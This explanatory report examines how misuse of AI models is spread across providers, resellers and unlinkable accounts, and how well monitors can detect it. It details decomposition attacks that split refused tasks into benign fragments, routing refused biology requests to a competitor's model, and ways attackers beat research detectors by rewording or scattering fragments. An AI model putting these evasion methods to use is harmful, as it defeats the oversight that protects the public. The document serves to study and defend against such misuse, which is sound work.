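Some people use models from several providers because the models do different jobs. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than twenty dating apps, on which AI personas posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, and an image model made pictures for the profiles. A single conversation, viewed alone, looked like ordinary role-play because the deception depended on what the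 app had told the user. The studio probably chose its models for what they could do rather than to hide the scheme, but no provider handled all of it.

Other people switch providers when one refuses. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had built in a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can also help develop vaccines. But the case shows that a refusal by one provider may only redirect a request if another capable model will answer it.

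Anthropic could learn about the fallback because the developers were using Claude to build the platform, and Claude later wrote much of the code that routed biology requests elsewhere. If they had used a different coding model, Anthropic might have seen only the requests it blocked. The operator regained access within days of the bans, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

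Zhipu also chose models by the strength of their safeguards, according to Anthropic. It wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models and first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. After Fable's safeguards interfered, Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. The other company's model solved hacking challenges, while Claude mostly graded its answers. This account makes Anthropic's newest safeguards look good, but in it Anthropic also concedes that an older Claude model was easier to misuse.

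OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) also found that the people OpenAI banned increasingly appeared to use more than one company's models. Its example is an influence operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats the finding and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example.

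In a Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic credits the tip with leading it to an account on its own service that was producing political tweets in batches of fifty. Each company had seen part of the activity. The tweets were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, but they don't appear to have influenced anyone outside the network.

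Some people have also combined a provider's model with one they run themselves. A China-based researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences and connected the software to a model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a mass-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude, but the platform kept running. In both cases, the local model was part of the finished system, and Anthropic doesn't report that either person used it to answer the fragments that Claude refused.

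### Gaps in the record

All these reports come from companies describing their own services. The companies decide which cases to publish, how much detail to give and how confident to sound. They have reason to withhold some details, because fully explaining how they linked a set of accounts would help future attackers avoid detection. They also have commercial and political interests in which cases they publish. Tips and matching reports from other companies make some findings more credible, but those companies often have similar interests.

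The published cases aren't a representative sample either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity rather than typical misuse. A larger dataset from Anthropic summarizes the activity of each of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This gives a broader picture of the misuse that Anthropic detects, but the 832 accounts could belong to far fewer people, and summaries of individual accounts may miss a task divided between several of them.

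Each company also sees only the activity on its own service. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes the company as "only one part of the world of AI". Much of the evidence about the use of other providers comes from users who revealed their wider plans, for example by asking one model to write code or prompts for another, so more careful users would leave less evidence.

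The reported cases therefore probably overrepresent people who sent many requests, kept coming back or left traces that linked their accounts, such as a shared payment method. Someone who split one small task among three providers might never appear in a threat report. The lack of a clear public example is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

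## What do resellers and cloud platforms hide from the model's developer?

Many people use a model through an app, a cloud platform or a reseller, and the developer learns only what these businesses pass on about them. Anthropic found that the reseller networks behind the Chinese copying campaigns spread their traffic across its own API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) and third-party cloud platforms. Even a developer that monitors its own accounts well may see only part of such traffic.

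### From the user to the model

Suppose a student asks a question in a homework app. The company behind the app has her email address, payment details and earlier questions. It uses its own account to send the new question to an aggregator, which offers many developers' models through one interface. The aggregator forwards the question to a cloud platform, which runs the model on its own servers and returns the answer.

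The aggregator knows the app company and how it pays, but it doesn't know the student. The cloud platform knows only the aggregator. Both handle the text of the question, but the model's developer may not receive it. Each company can suspend its own customer, so if the cloud platform banned the aggregator, it would affect every app that the aggregator serves. Only the app company can block the student alone, unless it sends an ID that lets the others do so too.

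Most requests take a shorter route:

| Route | What the developer knows about the user | Who takes the user's payment | Who can read the request | Who can cut off this user alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | Account and payment details | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud platform | Usually little | The platform | The platform's automated systems and sometimes its staff; the developer only under some terms | The platform |
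| Authorised aggregator | At most an ID | The aggregator, or the app that uses it | The aggregator and whoever runs the model | The aggregator or the app; the developer if it receives an ID |
| Application company | At most an ID | The application company | The application company and whoever runs the model | The application company; the developer if it receives an ID |
| Unauthorised reseller | Nothing reliable | The reseller | The reseller and whoever runs the model | The reseller |

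### What a cloud platform passes on

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection* says that the Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts in which the models run, and that the models' developers have no access to those accounts.

Developers can still get some information by contract. Under older terms for Claude on Bedrock, AWS told Anthropic how much a customer used the model and whether anyone had submitted harmful content, but not what the content was. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's cloud platform, Anthropic also received usage data without content. The fragments in a decomposition attack probably wouldn't trigger a notice about harmful content.

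AWS therefore does much of the monitoring itself. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may email a customer about a possible violation found by its automated systems, and can suspend a customer who doesn't reply or won't comply. For most OpenAI models on the platform, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on it. This record would probably leave out most fragments too.

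InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that, from June 2026, anyone using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With earlier Claude models, this content had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since labelled that arrangement "legacy". AWS's *Data retention* describes an alternative for developers that insist on human review, in which AWS's staff review the content and the developer sees none of it.

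AWS can then look back over a Bedrock customer's requests, but not those the same customer sends directly to Anthropic. Bedrock customers can choose a setting that guarantees zero retention, except for models whose developers require a review.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect repeated abuse. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access, explains that customers with confidential or legally regulated data can apply to turn this monitoring off if they seem unlikely to misuse the service. Microsoft then stores none of their prompts, as under zero data retention.

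### What contracts ask of intermediaries

Because developers can't see most end users, their contracts make intermediaries responsible for those users. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's platform require customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their own users follow Anthropic's rules, and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. Microsoft holds customers responsible for what their end users do, and requires them to have measures to detect fraud when people sign up for and use their products.

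Anthropic and Microsoft also restrict resale. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, which ConductAtlas reproduces in its database of companies' terms, forbid customers to resell access without Anthropic's express approval. Microsoft's customers may not rent, lend or sublicense its services without permission.

It makes sense to give these duties to the company that deals with the user, but they are hard to enforce because a developer that can't see the end users can't tell whether anyone is checking them. An intermediary that promised to answer questions about a user can also do little to keep that promise if it kept no records.

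Developers also ask intermediaries to attach a scrambled end-user ID to each request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends these IDs but doesn't require them. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it, then cuts off its access to the model if the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days. If the requests carry IDs, OpenAI can block a single end user instead, which gives an honest application company a good reason to supply them. OpenAI then relies on that company to stop the blocked person from opening another account.

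Aggregators can pass the IDs along. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* says the company mixes the user ID its customer supplies into a scrambled identity, which it sends to providers that require one. If the customer supplies no ID, all of its users share one identity, so a block that one user triggers can affect them all. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that forwards IDs to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, even when OpenAI's or Anthropic's models run on another company's cloud.

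An ID like this only distinguishes users within one product. Someone who uses two apps would normally have two unrelated IDs, and for visitors who haven't signed in, Vercel suggests an ID that lasts for a single session. Accurate IDs would let a stateful monitor follow each end user separately, but the developer has to trust the intermediary, since a dishonest reseller can send whatever IDs it likes.

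### Two opposite errors

Without reliable user IDs, a developer can mistake one attacker for several customers, or many unrelated people for a single customer. With a large reseller, it can easily make both mistakes at once.

A reseller might have 1,000 customers and five accounts at one developer. One of the customers is an attacker who needs ten fragments. If the reseller assigns each customer to a fixed account, with 200 on each, the attacker shares an account with 199 harmless customers, and all 200 lose access when the developer bans it. The ban is correct when counted by account, because the account did carry an attack, but it wrongly hits 199 of the 999 harmless customers, a false positive rate of about 20% when counted by person. The reseller can then move all 200 customers to a new account, which also restores the attacker's access.

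If the reseller instead spreads each customer's requests evenly over all five accounts, each account's history contains only two of the ten fragments, mixed in with many unrelated requests. To stop the attacker, the developer would have to ban all five accounts, which would also cut off the 999 harmless customers.

A shared account can also set off a false alarm when none of its users is an attacker. Suppose a monitor flags any account with requests for A, B and C within a month, and that 1% of harmless people ask for each of them in that time. If the three requests are unrelated, the chance that one person makes all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if 200 harmless people share an account, the chance that at least one of them asks for A is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance that the account's history contains all three requests is about 65%, so the monitor would flag most of these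 shared accounts.

A developer can probably recognise many shared accounts by their volume and range of topics. But this only shows that many people use the account, and a legitimate application company's account would look much the same.

### The Chinese grey market

The best-documented unauthorised resellers serve people in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell access. Chinese developers call these services *transfer stations*. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the market in ChinaTalk. The resellers forward requests from servers outside China, so the model's developer sees the reseller's IP address instead of the customer's. Their customers include professors, students, hobbyists, companies and other resellers, who add another layer between the user and the model's developer.

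Resellers usually charge about 1 yuan for usage that would cost 1 dollar from Anthropic, and Qian puts the discount at 70% to 90%. They can charge less partly by exploiting free credits, discounts and flat-rate subscriptions. They also use accounts bought with stolen or fraudulent credit cards, which can cost them almost nothing, but Qian says it's difficult to verify how large a share these make up.

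Resellers can also save money by quietly sending a request to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. They may also be able to sell their logs, since every prompt and answer passes through their servers. Logs of coding work can contain long problem-solving sessions that would be useful for training other models. According to Qian, several Chinese developers describe cheap access as a way to attract customers and the logs as the real source of profit. Some also warn that resellers could use the data for fraud or blackmail.

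Qian adds that nobody has verified whether resellers systematically collect and sell logs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* omits this caveat and reports the practice as fact. Anthropic later claimed that SenseTime bought transcripts of people using Claude through intermediaries. This is some evidence that such a trade exists, but it doesn't establish how common it is.

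Few operators run the whole business. Some supply accounts, others run the servers, and others find customers. When a developer bans a reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian writes that a new service can be running within hours. Her evidence comes from public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, so it's more informative about how the market works than about its size. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes the same kind of service. In it, an Anthropic spokesperson says the company uses identity verification and other detection systems, and has worked to disrupt the networks.

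Most of this demand seems to come from people who want an ordinary product but can't buy it, or who want it more cheaply. Qian points out that the same services could hide a decomposition attack. Even a reseller that held every fragment would have little reason to look for a pattern among them.

### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals without a clear public identity ran 15 of them. Only one of the 17 had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time the paper was written.

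The researchers tested three of these services in depth, with eight models on each. (Qian and Tom's Hardware both write that the researchers audited all 17.) To identify which model was answering, they compared its replies to a set of test questions with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (46%) failed this check. Two of the services sold access to GPT-5, but the answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions, so errors in the method probably don't explain most of the failures.

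Failing the check doesn't always mean that the buyer got something worse, since in four of the eleven cases the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company. All three services passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored only about 37% on a medical exam through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They found no clear relation between a service's prices and how much accuracy it lost, although 24 combinations are too few to rule one out.

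Buyers find this hard to notice because they see only the model's answers. As *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains, they can't inspect the model's parameters or the servers it runs on.

Substitution also makes the grey market less dependable for an attacker. Someone who splits a task to use a strong model might unknowingly get a weak one for some fragments, which would reduce the misuse uplift. Zhang and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, and with one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API but about 0.67 through the three services. The audit covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so it didn't measure how often resellers replace Claude.

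### Stolen credentials

Some resellers use accounts that belong to someone else. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images with OpenAI's image model on Azure. (An API key is a code that software sends with each request to identify the account.) Microsoft sued in December 2024 and named four people two months later. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members built the tools, others sold access, and the rest used that access, often to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

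According to Microsoft's complaint, the network passed its users' requests through its own server and sent them to Azure with stolen keys, which made each request appear to come from the company whose key it carried. The network's server logged the prompts and kept copies of the images, so the resellers probably knew more than Microsoft did about who was asking for what.

Microsoft said in its public announcement that the group carried out the thefts with credentials collected from public sources, but in the complaint it admits that it doesn't know exactly how the group got all of the keys.

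The size of the operation is also uncertain. Microsoft published an email whose sender claimed that one of the servers had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft thinks several of the emails it received came from members trying to blame each other. The complaint also lists three people who used the stolen access but didn't appear to have broken Microsoft's content rules.

Banning the account would have punished the victim, a real customer who might have passed every identity check. Cancelling the stolen key is fairer, but it doesn't stop a thief who has other stolen keys.

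Microsoft also took legal action against the intermediary, using a court order to seize a website the group depended on. Members then began to accuse one another in chats that Microsoft was monitoring. Lawsuits like this need some link to the court's territory. Microsoft sued in Virginia and argued that the court had authority partly because the organisations that manage .org and .net addresses, both of which the group used, are based there. This approach would be harder to use against a reseller with no such links to the United States.

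## How well can one provider detect a task spread over many accounts?

A provider can sometimes tell that several accounts are being used for the same task without knowing who owns them. It can link the accounts by identity signals, such as a shared payment method or coordinated timing, or group requests by what they ask for.

Identity signals can link accounts even when their requests have nothing in common, but only if the accounts share something the provider records. Little public evidence shows how accurate this linking is, probably because publishing the signals would help people avoid them.

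Grouping by content can work on accounts that have nothing else in common, provided the requests are recognisably related. Nearly identical prompts, like those Chinese companies sent when copying Claude, are fairly easy to group, but the fragments of a harmful task may look nothing like one another.

### One user's most suspicious requests

In their benchmark paper measuring misuse uplift, Brown and colleagues also tested a content-based detector that works within one account. It keeps a buffer of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. A classifier can read only a limited number of requests at once (Brown and colleagues assume about thirty), so if it read only the latest ones, a harmful request would drop out of view after enough harmless ones.

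A copy of Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on examples of the attacks, scores each request separately. Up to thirty of the highest-scoring requests are kept in a buffer. When a new request arrives, a second classifier reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or harmless. The provider refuses all further requests from a user labelled harmful. The simulated users had sent between 10 and 400 earlier requests.

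Brown and colleagues measured how well this worked using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With the general-purpose model Llama-3-70B as the second classifier, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the trained Llama-Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer seems to help most when a capable model reads it. The lower figure in each pair appears to be for sorting single prompts and the higher one for sorting users, which is easier because there is more to read.

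An AUC doesn't say how many harmless users a provider would block, because that depends on where it sets the threshold. When Brown and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of the buffer's alarms were correct. This hardly changed as harmful prompts went from one in ten to one in 4,000, whereas a detector that judged each prompt alone fell from 16% to almost zero. The buffer therefore copes well with dilution, but most of its alarms are still false. (The paper labels the remaining 81% to 87% a false positive rate. It is really the share of alarms that are false, which is different from the share of harmless users who get flagged.)

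The buffer doesn't help if an attacker sends twelve fragments from twelve accounts, because each account's buffer then contains only one fragment. The provider would have to link the accounts by some other means and then merge their buffers.

### Comparing requests across accounts

In a second paper, from May 2026, Brown and colleagues describe a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive. To test it, they built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided hard cybersecurity exercises among GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only part of the task. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A monitor that examined each conversation separately caught about a fifth of the attacks at modest false positive rates.

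The new monitor starts with this kind of separate reading. A standard monitor, GPT-4.1 mini in the tests, reads each request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the same text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

The system then compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the system adds the request to that cluster and shifts the centre slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster. The system records each cluster's suspicious requests, without duplicates, whichever accounts they came from.

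Most requests go no further. The system escalates a request to a second language model if the request's score is high but not high enough for outright refusal, or if its cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions. To check the cluster, the system adds up its highest scores. If the threshold were 2, for example, five requests scoring 0.45 each would total 2.25 and trigger a review, although none looks alarming alone. The second model reads the current request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. It is instructed to treat a pattern across several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

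This order of steps keeps the cost down. For each request, the cost grows as:

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC

The first term is the computation used by the standard monitor. In the second, M is the number of clusters and d is the length of an embedding. C is the computation needed for a review, and q is 1 if the request is reviewed and 0 if it isn't. Regrouping all N earlier conversations for every new request would take on the order of dN² operations, and N is much larger than M. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor alone.

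For the main test, Brown and colleagues inserted 50 attack tasks into streams of harmless conversations taken from records of coding agents and web chats. The streams had either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the researchers repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and defined the false positive rate as the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

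| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor's advantage is clearest in the last two rows, where both monitors catch 85% of the attacks but the stateful one interrupts fewer than half as many harmless conversations. One of the streams had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. At these rates, the stateful monitor would interrupt about 1,170 of the harmless ones and the standard monitor about 2,450.

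The standard monitor caught at least 55% of the attacks in the traffic tests, compared with a fifth in the first experiment. Its headline failure rate therefore makes the stateful monitor look more necessary than the traffic tests do.

The stateful monitor also detected attacks sooner, which Brown and colleagues measure by the number of turns an attacker takes before a refusal. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the 99th percentile fell from 37.2 turns to 25.4. Missed attacks count at their full length, so part of this improvement comes from the stateful monitor catching more attacks (85.0%, compared with 68.3% for the standard monitor in this comparison). An attacker can still collect many answers in 25 turns.

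Brown and colleagues say that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Their published rates don't clearly show this. The advantage is about 11 points when the ratio of harmless to attack traffic is 100 to 1, and between 6 and 12 points at 10 to 1, but these comparisons use different false positive rates. The rates show more clearly that detection gets harder for both monitors. To catch around 85% of attacks, the stateful monitor had to interrupt about 3% of harmless conversations at 10 to 1 and 4.3% at 100 to 1. The ratio at a large provider is presumably far higher than 100 to 1, so these results probably overstate how well the monitor would work there.

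Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that one attack could be scattered across neighbouring clusters, which delayed its review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues then changed the system to check several related clusters and show the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

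The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which the attackers tried to manipulate the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. It was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same jailbreak in many sessions. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Detection without any account data

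*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses no account data. It treats all requests from all customers as one anonymous stream, on the assumption that an attacker can make any identity signal useless, so it has to recognise related fragments from the text alone. Bowen Sun, the first author, also led the work on linkable groups and access coalitions.

Ordinary embeddings aren't good at linking the fragments of one task, because they place texts about similar subjects close together and the fragments may be about quite different subjects. TwinGate therefore uses two encoders, which are models that turn text into embeddings. The researchers left one, an ordinary encoder, unchanged and trained the other to place fragments that serve the same malicious aim close together, whatever their subjects.

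The training minimises the following loss for each malicious request i in a batch:

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_i·z_j/τ) ]

Here z_i is the embedding of request i, and P(i) is the set of other requests in the batch that serve the same aim. The product z_i·z_p is large when two embeddings are similar, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator covers every other request in the batch. The loss is therefore small when a malicious request is close to the requests that share its aim and far from all others. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes malicious requests away from them without pulling all harmless requests together.

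The training data also includes the complete malicious request behind each set of fragments, which gives fragments that look unrelated a common target to move towards. The detector did much worse when trained without these requests. The test stream contained only the fragments.

When a new request arrives, TwinGate first uses the ordinary encoder to look for a near-duplicate in its history. If there is one, the new request gets the same decision as the old one. This stops the second encoder from treating a popular harmless question as a coordinated attack, but a mistake can also carry over to everyone who later asks the same question. If there is no near-duplicate, TwinGate compares the second encoder's embedding of the request with the stored ones and blocks the request if any is close enough.

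The first fragment of an attack normally gets through because the detector has nothing to match it against. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received between one and two answers on average. Requiring three matches instead of one made the detector more cautious but lowered the share of attacks it caught from 77% to 51%.

Sun and colleagues trained and tested TwinGate on a dataset of more than 3.62 million requests. It contains 603,842 standalone harmless requests, fragments of 250,625 harmless tasks, and fragments of 8,681 malicious aims. The same three models split both the harmless and the malicious tasks, so TwinGate couldn't tell them apart by recognising one model's writing style. The researchers reserved a tenth of the data for testing and kept all the fragments of each task together, which left roughly 870 malicious aims that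 TwinGate hadn't seen in training.

On this test, TwinGate blocked at least one fragment for more than 76% of malicious aims (its recall) and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests (its false positive rate). A monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10% on the same test. The comparison is a little unfair, since a monitor designed to follow one user would presumably have its window filled with strangers' requests in an anonymous stream. TwinGate still performed well on fragments from a splitting model that was left out of its training data.

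### Attackers who know the detector

Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against an automated attacker that could keep trying. TwinGate reduced the attack success rate from about 99% to about 9%, which is lower than a recall of 0.76 would suggest. TwinGate stored the attacker's failed attempts, which made later ones easier to recognise.

Having another model reword the fragments raised the success rate to about 16%. An attacker who had a full copy of the trained encoder and could optimise each request against it reached 18%. Extra attempts made little difference. In another test, the attacker knew harmless users' questions in advance and tried to get them blocked, but the false positive rate stayed at about 0.002.

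The paper also argues theoretically that splitting a task more finely soon becomes impractical. Suppose each fragment in TwinGate's memory rules out a share γ of the wordings that could otherwise get through. Finding an acceptable i-th fragment then takes on the order of 1/(1 − γ)^(i−1) tries. If γ is one half, the tenth fragment takes about 512 tries but the third takes only about four, so the argument offers little reassurance about tasks with only a few parts. It also assumes that each stored fragment rules out wordings roughly independently of the others.

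Memory is another constraint. On a server with four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second. At that speed, one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could store only about an hour's traffic, or about 6 million requests. Merging similar old requests reduces the storage needed. In a test with fragments spread as far apart as possible, TwinGate worked almost as well with 25% of the storage. Its performance began to fall at 15% and dropped sharply at 10%. A large provider could buy more hardware, but a longer memory also means keeping some record of every customer's requests, which customers who pay for zero data retention may not accept.

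### What a rate of 0.002 means

A false positive rate of 0.002 means 2,000 wrong blocks per million harmless requests. If ten attacks were hidden among those million requests, a detector with a recall of 0.76 would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly block about 260 harmless requests for each attack caught. With a hundred attacks, it would wrongly block about 26 for each one caught. At 1,700 requests a second, TwinGate would process about 147 million requests a day and wrongly block up to 294,000 of them.

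Whether this is tolerable depends on what the provider does with an alarm. If it only refuses the request, most people will be annoyed and move on. If a person has to spend three minutes checking each alarm, 2,000 alarms take 100 hours. Banning an account after a single alarm would be hard to justify at these rates.

The rate also looks better than it is because it is measured per request rather than per conversation. If TwinGate's errors are independent, a harmless conversation of ten requests has a 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, chance of at least one wrong block, which is in the same range as the 1.47% to 4.30% that Brown and colleagues report for whole conversations. For someone who sends a hundred harmless requests, the chance is about 18%.

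In practice, the errors probably aren't independent. Most people might never have a request blocked, while a toxicologist or a security researcher might have one blocked every week. An average over all requests wouldn't show this difference.

### Was the harmless traffic difficult enough?

These false positive rates depend on the harmless traffic used to measure them. A detector can easily separate questions about weapons from requests for recipes, but it is much harder to separate harmful requests from harmless ones chosen to resemble them.

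| Detector | Attacker's requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user buffer | Fragments of questions that guarded models refuse | Fragments of hazardous-knowledge questions that the models answer |
| Online monitor | Parts of security exercises, presented as ordinary engineering | Conversations with coding agents and web chats |
| TwinGate | Fragments of malicious aims from four safety benchmarks | General instructions and chats, some of them split into fragments |

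The buffer had the most realistic test, because the harmful and harmless requests were both fragments of questions about dangerous subjects. This may be one reason its results look the weakest. But the harmless fragments came from different questions than the harmful ones, so they weren't matched controls. The labels are also debatable, since a fragment counted as harmless if models would answer the question it came from, regardless of what someone might do with the answer.

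The online monitor's task was easier than it would be at a real provider. The attacker's agents were analysing files and programs for security exercises, while the harmless traffic was mainly ordinary software work and web chats, so the monitor could have done well partly by telling security work apart from everything else. Real providers have many customers who do legitimate security work, including students who practise on exercises like these. The test policy treated all such exercises as forbidden, and according to the reviewing model's instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

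Using related exercises also suited a detector that relies on ordinary embeddings, because requests from several agents working on one target may share details that put them in the same cluster. Sun and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings did very badly on their fragments, which were short questions with no shared target. Together, these findings suggest that the online monitor's success may not carry over to attacks that consist of general questions.

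TwinGate's harmless traffic was larger and more varied, but Sun and colleagues had removed every request that a safety classifier flagged. That was a reasonable way to keep malicious requests out of the harmless set, but it probably also removed many legitimate questions about drugs, weapons or hacking, which a detector is most likely to get wrong. The harmless fragments showed that TwinGate wasn't just recognising split tasks, but not that it could distinguish a malicious fragment from a harmless question about the same dangerous subject.

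For people who work on sensitive subjects, all three false positive rates are therefore likely to be higher than reported. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues retested TwinGate and a version of the online monitor against matched controls, and neither stopped the attacks at an acceptable false positive rate.

### What providers say they use

Providers have published much less about their own detectors. Besides its analysis of summarised interactions, Anthropic has described Clio, a system that groups millions of conversation snippets by content and can reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues note in their benchmark paper that the description of Clio includes no quantitative evaluation. They also point out that regrouping everything periodically is too slow and expensive to stop an attack in real time. It is better suited to investigations after the provider has released the answers.

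According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. They also present the case as proof that attackers already spread tasks over many accounts, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes in its own report.

OpenAI's public descriptions focus on individual accounts and their owners. Neither company's descriptions give a recall or false positive rate for attacks spread over several accounts, so they don't show whether the systems in use do better or worse than the research detectors.

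## When is detection from requests alone impossible?

TwinGate and the online monitor work because the fragments of a task share something that most ordinary traffic lacks. A monitor has no such signal if harmless users ask for the same things as the attacker and nothing links the attacker's accounts.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) described an early form of the problem, showing that a user can build a forbidden output from permitted ones. It concluded that filtering can't guarantee safety without severely restricting what a model is useful for, and recommended access controls and user monitoring instead. Glukhov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their work on information leakage. In an August 2026 paper on unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues calculated how much usefulness must be lost when the provider can't connect an attacker's accounts.

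### What each side can do

The proofs are about tasks that the provider's model refuses when asked outright, that the attacker's local model can't complete alone, and that split into fragments the provider would allow individually. In each fragment, the attacker asks for one *operation*, a piece of functionality that the finished task needs. The attacker succeeds by receiving every operation.

The attacker can word the requests in any way, send them in any order, use identities that the provider can't link, and try again after a refusal.

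Sun and colleagues consider an idealized defender. It sees every request so far and knows which linkable group each one came from, including whatever the provider can infer from accounts, timing and routing. It has unlimited computing power and can look up exactly which operation each request would supply. But it has to allow or block each request before seeing later ones, and it doesn't know who combines the answers. Any limit on this defender also applies to real monitors that rely on the same records, because they are less capable.

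### Two worlds with the same records

The proof compares two scenarios with identical logs, one in which a single attacker sends the requests for A, B and C and one in which three strangers send them.

Suppose the same monitor runs in both worlds, using the same random numbers for any random choices it makes. When the first request arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. Its records are then still identical when the second request arrives, so it makes the same decision again, and so on through the last request.

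The monitor can't make the right decision in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task in the first world. If it blocks one, it refuses a harmless user in the second.

Further analysis of the same records doesn't help. The provider could have another model summarise the requests, examine the main model's internal activity, or draft the answers before deciding whether to release them, but the results would be the same in both worlds. The proof doesn't rule out that the provider might read a draft and remove something useful from it, but the draft wouldn't reveal who was going to combine the answer with what.

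Real attackers may leave traces that harmless users don't, such as a shared payment method. The proof applies when those traces are missing. In that case, the provider can't stop attacks without also turning away harmless users.

### The cost of blocking

The more harmless users want the same operations as the attacker, the more of them the provider has to turn away. Sun and colleagues assume that, given everything the provider can see, the attacker's request for an operation is equally likely to be any of the matching requests. If ten harmless requests match the attacker's and the provider blocks the attacker's request half the time, it will also block five of the ten on average.

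The defender can stop a task by blocking one of its operations, so it should block the one that the fewest harmless users request. Suppose a task needs three operations, which 10, 4 and 30 harmless users also request. Blocking the second operation stops the attack and turns away four harmless users. If the defender is willing to turn away only two on average, it can block that operation half the time, and the attacker succeeds the other half.

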